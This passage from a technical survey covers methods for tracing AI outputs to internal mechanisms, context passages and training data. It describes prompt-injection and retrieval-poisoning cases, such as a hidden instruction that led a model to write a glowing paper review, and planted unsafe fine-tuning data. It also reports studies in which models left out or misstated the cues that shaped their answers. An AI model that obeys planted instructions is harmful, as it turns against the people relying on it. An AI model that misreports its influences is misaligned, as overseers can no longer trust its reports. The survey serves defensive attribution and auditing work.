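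The ranking placed a backup head above an ordinary head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that examined only the intact model. It no longer found the backups when the researchers instead disabled other sets of three heads, even though this did similar damage. The result is therefore specific to the main heads, which someone has to identify first. The evidence from other mechanisms is weaker. The growth in a head's effect agreed with separately measured repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank agreement was only 0.12, where 1 would be perfect.

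Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that anything switches on. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion weights whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. They then weakened the signal from these neurons in steps. At strength $\lambda = 1$ the signal is normal, at 0 it doesn't distinguish true from false, and at −1 it is the signal for the opposite answer. In this range, the contribution of a later component $r$ to the correct verdict was close to a straight line:

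$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

If the slope $\gamma_r$ is negative, the component counteracts the signal in proportion to the signal's strength. With a hypothetical $\text{own}_r$ of 0.5 and slope of −1.5, it contributes −1.0 in normal operation and +0.5 once the signal is removed. The component follows the same rule in both cases, though it may appear to compensate for the loss. Of 81 later components, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the results at other strengths fairly well. The usual ways of disabling a component, such as setting it to zero or to its average, amount to using a different $\lambda$ for each prompt, which may partly explain why self-repair looks so noisy.

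Ahmad and colleagues mainly tested one task, with a one-word answer, so nobody knows yet how general the rule is. On either account, removing parts in groups or weakening them by varying amounts is a better test than removing them one at a time.

### Patches that open an unused pathway

A patch can also give a false positive. Models often represent a concept as a direction in the hidden state, a weighted combination of many of its numbers. Researchers use a training procedure called distributed alignment search to find the direction that, when patched alone, best produces the intended change in the answer. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can change the answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

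The paper's simplest example is a network that takes a number $x$, computes the three hidden values $(x, 0, x)$, and adds the third value to twice the second, so it outputs $x$. The first value has no effect on the output. The second could affect it but is always 0, so only the third carries the input to the output.

Suppose the network receives 1, so its hidden values are (1, 0, 1). A researcher patches in activity from a run on 5, where the values are (5, 0, 5), but only along the direction that weights the first two values equally. This raises both by the same amount until their sum matches the other run's sum of 5, giving (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the network had received 5. The third value did not change. The output changed because the patch used the difference between the runs in the useless first value to raise the second, which is normally inactive.

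The researchers got a similar result in the small GPT-2 when they trained a direction in an MLP layer that earlier work had found unimportant for supplying the missing name. Patching that direction reduced the correct name's lead by 46.7 per cent, whereas patching the layer's whole activation increased it by 8 per cent. After they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on later layers, the lead fell by only 13.5 per cent. Makelov and colleagues also show that some weight edits are roughly equivalent to these patches. An edit could therefore succeed by activating a normally unused pathway in a layer that never stored the fact, which would help to explain what Hase and colleagues found.

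In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They applied the same test to the third value in the toy network, which both sides accept as the real route. Removing the part of that direction that the output ignores left only a fifth of the effect, an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject a correct explanation. They also consider the MLP patch a failure to find anything, because it made GPT-2 choose the other name in only 4.2 per cent of cases. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial shift still matters, because three components with such an effect could together change the answer.

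*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) offers a newer check that doesn't require settling that argument. It compares the effect of a learned direction with that of patching the whole hidden state at the same place, a patch that needs no training. The paper proves that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole. If one direction has a larger effect than the whole state, the rest of the state must be pushing the answer the other way. Training that rewards a larger effect will favor such directions. In six small models, the learned direction had a significantly larger effect than the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 places tested. Most of the excess disappeared when the researchers trained the direction to match the whole state's effect.

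This comparison flags the MLP direction but misses the one in the toy network, which changes the output exactly as much as the whole state does. It also flags a direction elsewhere in GPT-2 that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine, because that direction has an effect of 140.7 per cent, against 123.6 per cent for the whole state. An investigator can use the comparison to see how much of an effect the model itself produces at a given place, but not to establish that the model uses a particular direction.

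### Several explanations of one network

Even if every patch is sound, the evidence may support more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Many different circuits within it reproduced its output perfectly, and a single circuit fit several incompatible accounts of which logical steps its neurons carried out.

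The researchers also worked in the opposite direction. They started with a proposed algorithm and looked for neurons whose values matched its steps when they intervened on both the algorithm and the neurons. More than one algorithm passed this test perfectly, and a single algorithm could match several sets of neurons. Statisticians call a model non-identifiable when the data cannot determine a single set of parameter values, and Méloux and colleagues apply the term to explanations. They add that an explanation may not need to be unique if it only has to predict or control behaviour. Such an explanation may be enough for a developer who wants to fix the system, but two experts could still give a court incompatible accounts of the same output.

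### How far the analyst's choices change the answer

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured this disagreement for circuits in the smallest GPT-2 on the missing-name task. The study varied seven choices that an analyst has to make:

- the objective used to find the circuit
- the method of ablation
- the kind of corrupted prompt
- the metric for judging the circuit
- the threshold that sets its size
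- the wording of the prompts
- the random seed, which selects the prompts

Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale fixed the analysis plan before the main run. One of the seven discovery objectives crashed on this task, which left 15,840 combinations of settings, and 7,561 of these produced a circuit that met the size rule. For each circuit, a fixed program then stated whether the behaviour was mainly in early, middle or late layers and how widely it was spread, in a short statement like those a company might file under the EU's AI Act.

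Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common statement, at 41.1 per cent of the total, was that the behaviour was in early layers and widely distributed. The second most common, at 28.5 per cent, was that it was in late layers and sparse. In the median pair of circuits, only 4 per cent of the connections found in either circuit were in both.

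Some of this disagreement comes from comparing large circuits with small ones, so Mahale repeated the calculation under stricter conditions:

| Comparison | Pairs that disagree |
| --- | --- |
| All combinations | 73.2% |
| Same metric | 59.4% |
| Size left out of the statement | 57.3% |
| Size left out, and only circuits of equal size compared | 27.1% |
| Random circuits under the same conditions as the previous row | 38.2% |

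The metric mattered more than any other single choice, while the random seed hardly mattered at all. Even in the strictest comparison of discovered circuits, more than a quarter of pairs disagreed about which layers were responsible. But they disagreed less than random circuits of the same size, so the circuits do carry information about the model. (Without matching for size, the random circuits looked more consistent, but only because large random circuits include almost every component and so all give the same statement.)

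The exact figure of 73.2 per cent deserves less weight than the general pattern. The size rule discarded over half of the combinations, and it did so unevenly, keeping nearly all those that used one metric and only 22 per cent of those that used another. The study also covers only one small, old model and one task. Mahale had planned a replication on Pythia-160m, another small open model, but had not run it when the paper appeared in August 2026.

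Mahale proposes that anyone who files such a statement should list the defensible settings and report what share of them support it. The most lenient standard in the study required 80 per cent support, about twice what the most common statement had.

### Whether different circuits are different mechanisms

Two circuits can look different and still do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found 75 circuits in five Pythia models for a copying task, in which the model should predict "D" after "A B C D … A B C". Some circuits were found using common tokens and others using rare ones. The circuits for common and rare tokens had different connections, which could suggest that the model handles the two kinds of token differently.

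Further tests, however, suggested that the models handle rare and common tokens in the same way. Connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most circuits were enough to achieve at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. The researchers could also swap internal states between runs on common and rare tokens without disrupting the task. The same tests did detect a difference in small networks that the researchers had trained to use two different rules. They conclude that a discovery program returns one of many equivalent circuits, and suggest keeping only the connections that recur in most repeated runs.

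If Mahale's circuits were equivalent in this way, the disagreement would be mostly about wording. Mahale tested for equivalence by checking whether pairs of circuits got the same examples right. They agreed on 60 per cent of examples, but unrelated circuits also agree by chance. For example, two unrelated circuits that are each right 80 per cent of the time would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and here it was only 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

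This is good evidence that the circuits behave differently, but weaker evidence that they represent different mechanisms. The smallest circuits were right only about half the time, so many of their errors may be noise. But kappa also stayed below 0.05 for the largest circuits, which were right about 95 per cent of the time. Still, two circuits could share a mechanism and fail on different examples because the analyst disabled the rest of the model in different ways. Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for a shared mechanism more directly by swapping internal states, but they used a single discovery method and changed only the inputs. Nobody has yet run their swapping test on circuits found with different methods, the comparison that would matter if two experts disagreed about the financial assistant.

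## Which part of the input produced the output

The firm that runs the financial assistant can rerun the model with part of the input removed, although it cannot patch the model's activations. The software joins the system prompt, the client's message, the retrieved documents and the tool results into one sequence of tokens, so an instruction hidden in a document reaches the model in much the same way as one from the firm.

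### Removing one passage at a time

The simplest test is leave-one-out. The investigator divides the input into passages, deletes one, and measures how much less likely the original answer becomes. This doesn't require a new answer. The model gives a probability for each token of the old one, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer $R$. With context $C$, the score of passage $i$ is

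$$s_i = \log p(R \mid C) - \log p(R \mid C \text{ without } i)$$

Suppose the assistant has recommended the fraudulent product after retrieving three passages. Passage A is a brochure that promises a guaranteed return, B is a memo that repeats the promise, and C gives the firm's opening hours. The chance of the recommendation is 90 per cent if A or B is present and 10 per cent if both are missing (invented numbers). Deleting only A or only B leaves the chance at 90 per cent, because the other passage still contains the promise. A and B therefore each get a score of zero, the same as C.

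This is another case of overdetermination, which arises easily when documents repeat one another. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about a television series' release date. One text contains an injected instruction to answer "April 22, 2025", and another is a genuine announcement of that date. Leave-one-out may miss both texts, because when either is removed the other can still produce the same answer.

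One could instead give the model each passage alone and see which ones produce the answer. That finds A and B, but it fails when an answer needs several passages. If one passage states that Alice is taller than Bob and another that Bob is taller than Charlie, the model won't answer that Alice is taller than Charlie when given only one of them.

### Removing random subsets

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove many passages at once, in random combinations:

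1. Divide the context into sources, usually sentences, and draw random subsets that include each source with probability one half.
2. For each subset, delete everything else and compute the probability $p$ of the original answer. Convert it to log-odds, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, which can take any value and so suits a linear model better.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sources were present:

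$$\log\frac{p(v)}{1-p(v)} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if source $i$ was present and 0 if not, and the weight $w_i$ is its score. The fitting procedure, LASSO, penalises the total size of the weights, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. This suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sources. It also reduces the number of subsets needed. In one example, 32 were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

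In the brochure example, the log-odds are 2.2 when A or B is present and −2.2 when neither is. They are therefore always 2.2 when A is present, but when A is absent they are 2.2 half the time and −2.2 the other half, which averages 0. The weight of A is the difference, 2.2. By the same reasoning, B also gets 2.2 and C gets 0 (ignoring the LASSO penalty, which would shrink the weights slightly), so the method identifies both passages that leave-one-out missed.

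The fitted model is still wrong about what would happen if the firm deleted one of them:

| Passages kept | Actual chance of the recommendation | Chance predicted by the linear model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 90% | 96% |
| A or B alone | 90% | 75% |
| Neither | 10% | 25% |

The firm could conclude from the weights that deleting the brochure would help, when deleting it would have no effect. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest checking the model's predictions on a few held-out subsets, which would reveal the problem here.

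They also suspect that the method breaks down when many sources contain the same information, and the arithmetic supports this. Each extra copy of the promise halves the weights, so with five copies each gets only about 0.27. Only one random subset in 32 leaves out all five copies, so an investigator who draws 32 subsets has a 36 per cent chance of never seeing the answer change.

In tests with two small models on question answering and news summaries, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that ContextCite, using 32 subsets of the context, matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights and other baselines. When they planted an instruction in the context and the model obeyed it, ContextCite ranked that instruction first more than 95 per cent of the time. The method takes about 32 times as much computation as generating the answer, though the runs can be done in parallel.

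ContextCite has other failure cases. If a response reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", ContextCite may find no source for the second sentence, because the model can work it out from the first. Deleting a sentence from the context can also change what a neighbouring "he" refers to. And if the model learned a claim in training and doesn't need the context, every source gets a low score. For the financial assistant, low scores could therefore point to poisoned weights, but they could also mean that many documents made the same claim.

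### Finding a planted passage

Since 2025, several research teams have built methods for finding text that an attacker planted. TracLLM speeds up the search by scoring passages in groups. To find five passages among 200, it divides them into about ten groups, scores each group, keeps the five with the highest scores, splits those in half and repeats until each group holds one passage. The scores combine several methods, including Shapley values, which average a group's contribution across different combinations of the other groups. Wang, Zou and colleagues prove that this search with Shapley values finds every responsible passage in two cases, when all of them are needed and when any one is enough. The proof assumes that the search returns at least as many passages as are responsible, and real incidents may fit neither case.

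*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), from the same university, mostly avoids re-running the model on altered inputs to see whether the answer changes. It feeds the context and the answer to a model together and measures how much attention each passage receives from the answer's tokens. It averages only the five tokens in each passage that receive the most attention, because the rest are mostly noise. Redundancy is a problem here too, because several passages that support the same answer split the attention. *AttnTrace* therefore repeats the measurement on 30 random selections of the passages, each containing 40 per cent of them.

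The two papers report results on the same two tests. In one test, five of the 50 passages that a system retrieved were false. In the other, an attacker's instruction appeared five times in a long document. Each method had to name five passages, and precision is the share of those five that were planted.

| Method | Precision, false passages | Seconds | Precision, injected instructions | Seconds |
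| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave-one-out | 0.27 | 27 | 0.17 | 192 |
| Each passage alone | 0.77 | 2 | 0.94 | 4 |
| ContextCite, 500 subsets | 0.74 | 170 | 0.72 | 411 |
| Asking the model to cite | 0.68 | 1 | 0.22 | 2 |
| TracLLM | 0.80 | 135 | 0.94 | 404 |
| AttnTrace | 0.95 | 8 | 0.99 | 22 |

Leave-one-out did badly because each planted passage was generally enough on its own to produce the answer, which is also why testing each passage alone did so well. When the researchers planted two passages that produced the answer only together, TracLLM and AttnTrace still found 91 to 99 per cent of the planted passages.

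Attention weights alone do not show what caused an output, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that they worked almost as well as ContextCite on one model and poorly on another. The better evidence for AttnTrace comes from deleting the passages it flags, which in one test on GPT-5 cut the attacker's success rate from 60 per cent to zero. GPT-5's attention weights are not public, so the researchers used those of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. Using the same small model, AttnTrace took 36 seconds to search an 18,350-word scientific paper and find the hidden instruction that had led GPT-4o-mini to write a glowing review. A substitute model probably works best when the planted text clearly determines the answer, and less well when the answer depends on a quirk of the original model.

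Identifying the passage responsible may not be precise enough, since an attacker can insert one false sentence into an otherwise useful document. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) starts with a stored copy of the exact prompt and masks one passage at a time, rerunning the model after each change. It then does the same with sentences and phrases inside the most suspicious passage, and finally shortens the most suspicious phrase by repeated halving. Masking text in the stored prompt keeps the other retrieved documents the same. If the firm instead deleted the document from its files, the search could return a different one in its place, which might itself change the answer.

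The overlap with the planted text, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.86 to 0.98 on one dataset and 0.69 to 0.96 on a harder one, depending on the attack. These scores are less informative than they look. The program reports two pieces of text, one that matches the wrong answer and one that it found by masking, and the scores grade the first. They therefore measure mainly how well it finds where the wrong answer is written. On the harder dataset, 25 to 48 per cent of the answers from five of the six models matched no planted claim, which left nothing for the method to trace. (The sixth, GPT-5 mini, usually declined to answer.)

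All these methods start from an output that someone already considers wrong. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) presents TRACE, a program that looks for planted answers without knowing which answer the attacker wanted. TRACE was more accurate and took less time per question than RAGForensics, an earlier method that asks a language model to judge each document.

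The passage that produced the output may itself come from an earlier task. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that some agents store notes from one task and reuse them in later ones, so a harmless remark can later act as an instruction. If the financial assistant's recommendation traces back to a note in its memory, the firm still has to find the conversation in which the assistant wrote that note.

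### The instructions behind Grok's antisemitic posts

In July 2025, Grok, a chatbot that replies to posts on the social network X, made antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. Its developer, xAI, also operates it on X, and traced the posts to its own instructions. According to xAI's statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, the company noticed the posts on the morning of July 8 and ran "multiple ablations and experiments" to find the language responsible. It named three lines:

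- One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering.
- The third told it to reply like a human, keep the reply engaging and not repeat information from the post.

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that a software update, live for 16 hours, had brought back a set of deprecated instructions. In a passage of the statement reposted on *groks instructies*, xAI says the update was "independent of the underlying language model" and made Grok susceptible to users' posts, including extremist ones.

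That makes the instructions a plausible cause, but not the only one. None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler, and a different model given the same lines might only have been rude, so the effect must also have depended on how this model had learned to follow such instructions and on the posts it was replying to.

Outsiders could check only part of this account. After an earlier incident in May, xAI had said it would publish Grok's system prompts, so people could see some of the changes. PolitiFact notes that xAI updated the public instructions shortly before the antisemitic posts, telling Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. But *xAI explains the Grok Nazi meltdown* points out that xAI blamed different lines. Those deprecated lines came from a separate software change, and the public had no evidence beyond xAI's statement that Grok had received them.

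xAI also did not publish the posts it used in its tests, how often Grok misbehaved with and without each line, or whether it had tested the new public instructions in the same way. The last omission matters because the two sets of instructions overlap. If each was enough to produce some of the posts, removing the public lines alone would have changed little, and they would have looked harmless. An outsider who wanted to repeat the experiment would have needed the same version of Grok, the full instructions and the surrounding posts, and on July 9 xAI replaced that version with Grok 4.

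### Asking the model what influenced it

Asking the model which part of the input it used would take much less work. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such reports are reliable. They gave models questions along with a piece of information that pointed to a particular answer, such as a user's remark "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure". Each model had to end its response with a line naming any information its answer depended on, or "none".

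To find out whether the remark had influenced the answer, the researchers removed it and asked the question four more times. If the model had answered X with the remark but did so at most once without it, they counted the remark as influential. If the model gave X at least three times without the remark, or had not answered X with it, they counted the remark as non-influential. They left out cases where the model had answered X with the remark and did so exactly twice without it.

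Each model's score was its balanced accuracy, the average of two rates: how often it credited information that had influenced its answer, and how often it did not credit information that hadn't. A model that always answers "none" scores 0.50, as does one that always credits the user. Eleven leading commercial models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Claude Opus 5.5 credited only 10 per cent of the suggestions that had changed its answer. GPT-5.5 credited 55 per cent, but also 23 per cent of those that had made no difference.

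The researchers then trained four open models with a method called CREDIT. They took a model's own responses, replaced only the final line with one that matched the removal test, and fine-tuned the model on the result. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on user suggestions:

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Balanced accuracy | Influential suggestions omitted | Non-influential suggestions credited |
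| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 0.49 | 100% | 1% |
| Untrained, with the test explained in the prompt | 0.51 | 96% | 3% |
| Trained on shuffled labels | 0.50 | 78% | 22% |
| Trained to admit influence in its reasoning | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Trained with CREDIT | 0.86 | 14% | 14% |

The result with shuffled labels shows that the gain didn't come from merely learning to write the final line. But 0.86 is less impressive given that a much simpler rule, crediting the suggestion whenever the answer agrees with it, scores 0.76 to 0.89 across the models and question sets. The rule works because a model seldom gives a particular wrong answer unless someone suggested it. On a harder test, which includes only answers that agree with the suggestion, the rule is no better than chance. CREDIT raised Qwen3-8B's score on that test from 0.49 to 0.77, so the model had learned something about what its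 answers depend on. Zhou and colleagues do not claim that the model does this by introspection.

The removal test has the same weakness as leave-one-out. If a client's remark and a retrieved brochure both favour the fraudulent product, and either is enough on its own, neither counts as influential, and the test would treat "none" as the correct response. This case did not arise in the study because whenever a prompt contained two pieces of information, they conflicted.

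Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This text can supply useful leads about what influenced the output, but if it doesn't mention a document, that is weak evidence that the document had no effect. Zhou and colleagues cite experiments by Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) and by Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) in which models left influential cues out of their reasoning. Zhou and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen3-8B to report influence in its reasoning. Its reasoning still omitted 20 per cent of the influential suggestions and named 32 per cent of the non-influential ones as influences, though it scored 0.74, far better than the model's final answers.

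Models vary widely in how well they report the influence of the operator's own instructions. The researchers put an answer key in the system prompt of eight commercial models, and five scored higher at reporting its influence than at reporting that of user suggestions. Gemini 3.1 Pro credited the key in 92 per cent of the cases where the key had changed its answer, but GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini never did so in their 22 cases. CREDIT, whose training data included no system prompts, raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on them only from 0.62 to 0.63. An operator in xAI's position would probably learn more by deleting a line of the system prompt and running the model again than by asking the model about that line.

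## Which training data or training stage produced the output

If neither the documents nor the instructions in a prompt explain an output, it may come from what the model learned in training. Training-data attribution estimates how the output would have differed without certain training examples, in order to find its contributive sources.

The direct method is to delete an example $z$, retrain the model from scratch, and give both models the same prompt. Let $f(\theta)$ measure the behaviour of a model with weights $\theta$, for instance by the log-probability it gives to the disputed output. The effect of removing $z$ is $f(\theta_{-z}) - f(\theta)$, where $\theta_{-z}$ are the weights from training without $z$. This method needs a full training run for each example, and the result is noisy because a different random seed changes the model even when the data stay the same. Most methods therefore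 try to estimate the effect from the existing model.

### The influence function

The best-known estimate of how a training example affects a model's output is the influence function, which statisticians developed in the 1970s and Koh and Liang adapted to neural networks in 2017. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) sets out the derivation.

1. Training looks for the weights that minimise the average loss over $n$ examples, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i L(z_i, \theta)$. The loss $L$ is high when the model predicts an example badly. At the minimum, the slope of the average loss is zero.
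2. Now give example $z$ a little extra weight, $\epsilon$. This adds a slope of $\epsilon \nabla L(z, \theta)$, so the old weights are no longer at the minimum.
3. The distance to the new minimum depends on the curvature of the loss. The Hessian $H$, a matrix of second derivatives, records how the slope changes as the weights move. Moving them by $\Delta$ changes the slope by about $H\Delta$, which cancels the extra slope when $\Delta = -\epsilon H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \theta)$.
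4. Each example starts with a weight of $1/n$, so removing $z$ means setting $\epsilon = -1/n$.
5. Multiplying the movement of the weights by the slope of the behaviour, $\nabla f$, gives the change in behaviour:

$$f(\theta_{-z}) - f(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla f(\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \theta)$$

A training example gets a large score if learning it moves the weights in a direction that affects the output, especially a direction that the other examples constrain only weakly.

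A model with a single parameter $\theta$ shows how accurate the formula is. If the training data are 1, 2 and 9 and the loss is $(z - \theta)^2/2$, training sets $\theta$ to the mean, 4. The slope of the loss for the 9 is then 4 − 9 = −5 and the curvature is 1, so the formula predicts that removing the 9 will change $\theta$ by −5/3 ≈ −1.67. The actual change is −2.5, because the mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5.

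The prediction is too small because it uses the curvature from all three examples, although only two remain after the 9 is removed. For a mean, the true change is $(\theta - z)/(n-1)$ and the predicted change is $(\theta - z)/n$, so the prediction is two thirds of the true change with three examples and 99.9 per cent of it with a thousand. This error hardly matters with a large dataset, but neural networks introduce other errors.

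### What large models force on the method

A model with a billion weights has a Hessian with a billion billion entries, far too many to store. Zhu and Cangelosi describe two ways around this. LiSSA approximates the answer by repeated multiplication, often over thousands of rounds, without building the matrix. K-FAC treats each layer separately and approximates its curvature with two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a trillion entries with two million. EK-FAC is a more accurate variant of K-FAC.

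The derivation also assumes that training reached a minimum, but developers of large models usually stop before then. Some directions may then have zero or negative curvature, which makes the inverse undefined or unreliable. The usual fix, called damping, adds a constant to the curvature in every direction. In the example of the mean, adding 1 would halve the prediction to −0.83. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that such fixes move the estimate away from the effect of removing an example and retraining.

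The size of the gradients is also a problem, since each training example's gradient has one number for every weight in the model. *TRAK* (2023) and later methods such as TrackStar use random projection to compress each gradient to a much shorter list of numbers, which roughly preserves how similar any two gradients are.

Other methods follow the training run instead of assuming that it reached a minimum. Each example changes the weights at the step when the model processes it, and later steps shrink, enlarge or redirect that change. The example's estimated effect is the change that remains at the end of training, multiplied by the slope of the behaviour with respect to the weights. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* that existing formulas assume plain gradient descent, although most developers train with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales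 the update to each weight and carries over part of earlier updates.

For a Llama model with about a billion weights, correcting the formula raised the rank correlation between its scores and the results of retraining runs that left an example out of one step. The correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest learning rate (the setting that determines the size of each step) and from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest. So the same method can be fairly accurate for one training run and nearly useless for another on the same data.

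In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026), Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues trained one copy of the model for ten steps towards the disputed output and another for ten steps away from it. They then ranked the training examples by how much their loss differed between the two copies, with the largest difference first. To test the method on a few generated texts, they removed the 20 to 100 top-ranked passages and retrained a small model. Its loss on the generated texts rose more than when they removed the passages chosen by three other methods.

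### Testing the scores

The most faithful test of a method for scoring training examples is to train many models on random subsets of the data. For each subset, researchers add up the method's scores for its examples, then check whether the subsets with the highest totals produce the models that show the behaviour most strongly. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) note in *DATE-LM* that this takes hundreds of training runs, which is impractical for large models. A test that takes less compute is to plant examples with a known effect and check whether the method ranks them at the top.

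*DATE-LM* is a benchmark of three tasks, one of which comes close to the developer's problem in the financial assistant. Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations, fine-tuned models on the mixture, and asked each method to find the unsafe examples. In a harder version, the ordinary data included safe responses to toxic prompts, such as refusals. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for Llama 3.1 8B, where 1 is perfect:

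| Method | Ordinary conversations | With safe responses to toxic prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity of hidden states | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| LESS, a gradient-based attribution method | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Similarity of gradients | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| WildGuard, a safety classifier | 0.83 | 0.82 |

The attribution methods often picked the refusals because they resemble unsafe examples in style. WildGuard, which classifies the text of each example and does no attribution, was hardly affected. But it can find only the kinds of harm it has learned to recognise, so it might miss a friendly recommendation of a fraudulent investment.

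Another task was to trace facts to the training examples from which the model learned them. Jiao and colleagues replaced some names with false ones, such as Google for Microsoft, so that a method could not succeed just by matching words. The gradient methods then clearly beat BM25, a standard keyword search that gives most weight to rare shared words. On the 8-billion-weight model, however, comparing gradients found 62.6 per cent of the relevant examples, while comparing hidden states, which takes much less computation, found 62.5 per cent.

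In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated why attribution methods fail. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value, so that the model could have learned each fact only from the documents written about it. With one document per fact, TRAK found about 90 per cent of the right documents. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, TRAK found less than 10 per cent, and EK-FAC fell from 70 to 45 per cent. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the test question reduced TRAK's success rate to nearly zero.

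The problem arose partly because the standard loss gives almost no gradient for tokens the model already predicts confidently. At 99 per cent confidence, the loss scales the gradient down to a hundredth, even if the token states the fact being traced. Yu and colleagues removed this scaling and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one setting with 50 documents per fact, these changes raised the share found by a simple gradient comparison from 1 to 100 per cent. Removing the scaling also helped on an older test, described in *TRAK*, which traces facts that a model answers correctly only after fine-tuning.

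Low scores for repeated documents can be correct, however. The output is again overdetermined, so a method that accurately predicts the effect of deleting one document should give each of the 50 a low score. An investigator who wants to find all 50 needs a different ranking. This problem is probably common in training data, where the same claims recur on many web pages.

### Do the top-ranked examples teach the behaviour?

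Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. They trained small models in the style of GPT-2 from scratch, on up to 5.6 billion tokens, and controlled what the models could learn:

1. They removed every sentence they could find with a certain property, such as a grammatical construction or the two names in a fact.
2. They trained one model on all the data and another without those sentences, and kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong.
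3. For each of these questions, they checked how many of the ten most influential sentences had the property.

The table shows the results for the best of three influence methods:

| What the model had learned | Top-ten sentences with the property |
| --- | --- |
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | Up to 86% |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | Up to 51% |
| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | Up to 51% |
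| "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | Up to 30% |
| Facts, from a general collection of texts | Up to 35% |
| Facts, from Wikipedia | Up to 26% |

K-FAC did best on grammar and TrackStar on facts. Keyword search scored highest on the fourth row, at 100 per cent, because it can easily find sentences with "himself" by matching that word.

Many of the other top-ranked sentences were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, could help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". For the Wikipedia facts, 66 per cent of K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one of the two names, such as Paris without France, and 19 per cent mentioned both. A sentence about Paris alone can make a model more likely to say "Paris", so it may have contributed to the output. Sindlinger and colleagues cite an experiment by Dai and colleagues (2026), who removed influential sentences that did not contain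 the construction being tested. This lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences did.

The results for facts rest on less evidence than those for grammar. Removing the sentences lowered accuracy on facts by only three or four percentage points, which left 52 facts to test in one collection and 261 in the other. Deleting every sentence that linked the two names therefore left most of the models' correct answers unchanged. The study also trained only one pair of models for each setting, although influence scores are known to vary with the random seed.

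### Deleting the examples

If the scores are right, deleting the top-ranked examples should weaken the behaviour. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four open models with 1 to 7 billion weights. The researchers used EK-FAC to rank the fine-tuning examples by their predicted effect on whether a model declines to answer questions that have no known answer. They then changed 2.5 per cent of the examples and retrained each model from the same starting point, with the data in the same order. Deleting examples or counting them twice had weak and unstable effects that sometimes went in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses to teach the model to decline or to answer had much larger effects.

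They repeated the experiment on refusals of harmful requests with OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The table gives its safety score on the HarmBench test. The unmodified model scored 0.841. The middle column is for examples that supposedly encouraged refusals.

| Change | Examples chosen by influence | Random examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delete them | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Count them twice | 0.816 | 0.853 |
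| Rewrite the responses to refuse | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite the responses to comply | 0.416 | 0.631 |

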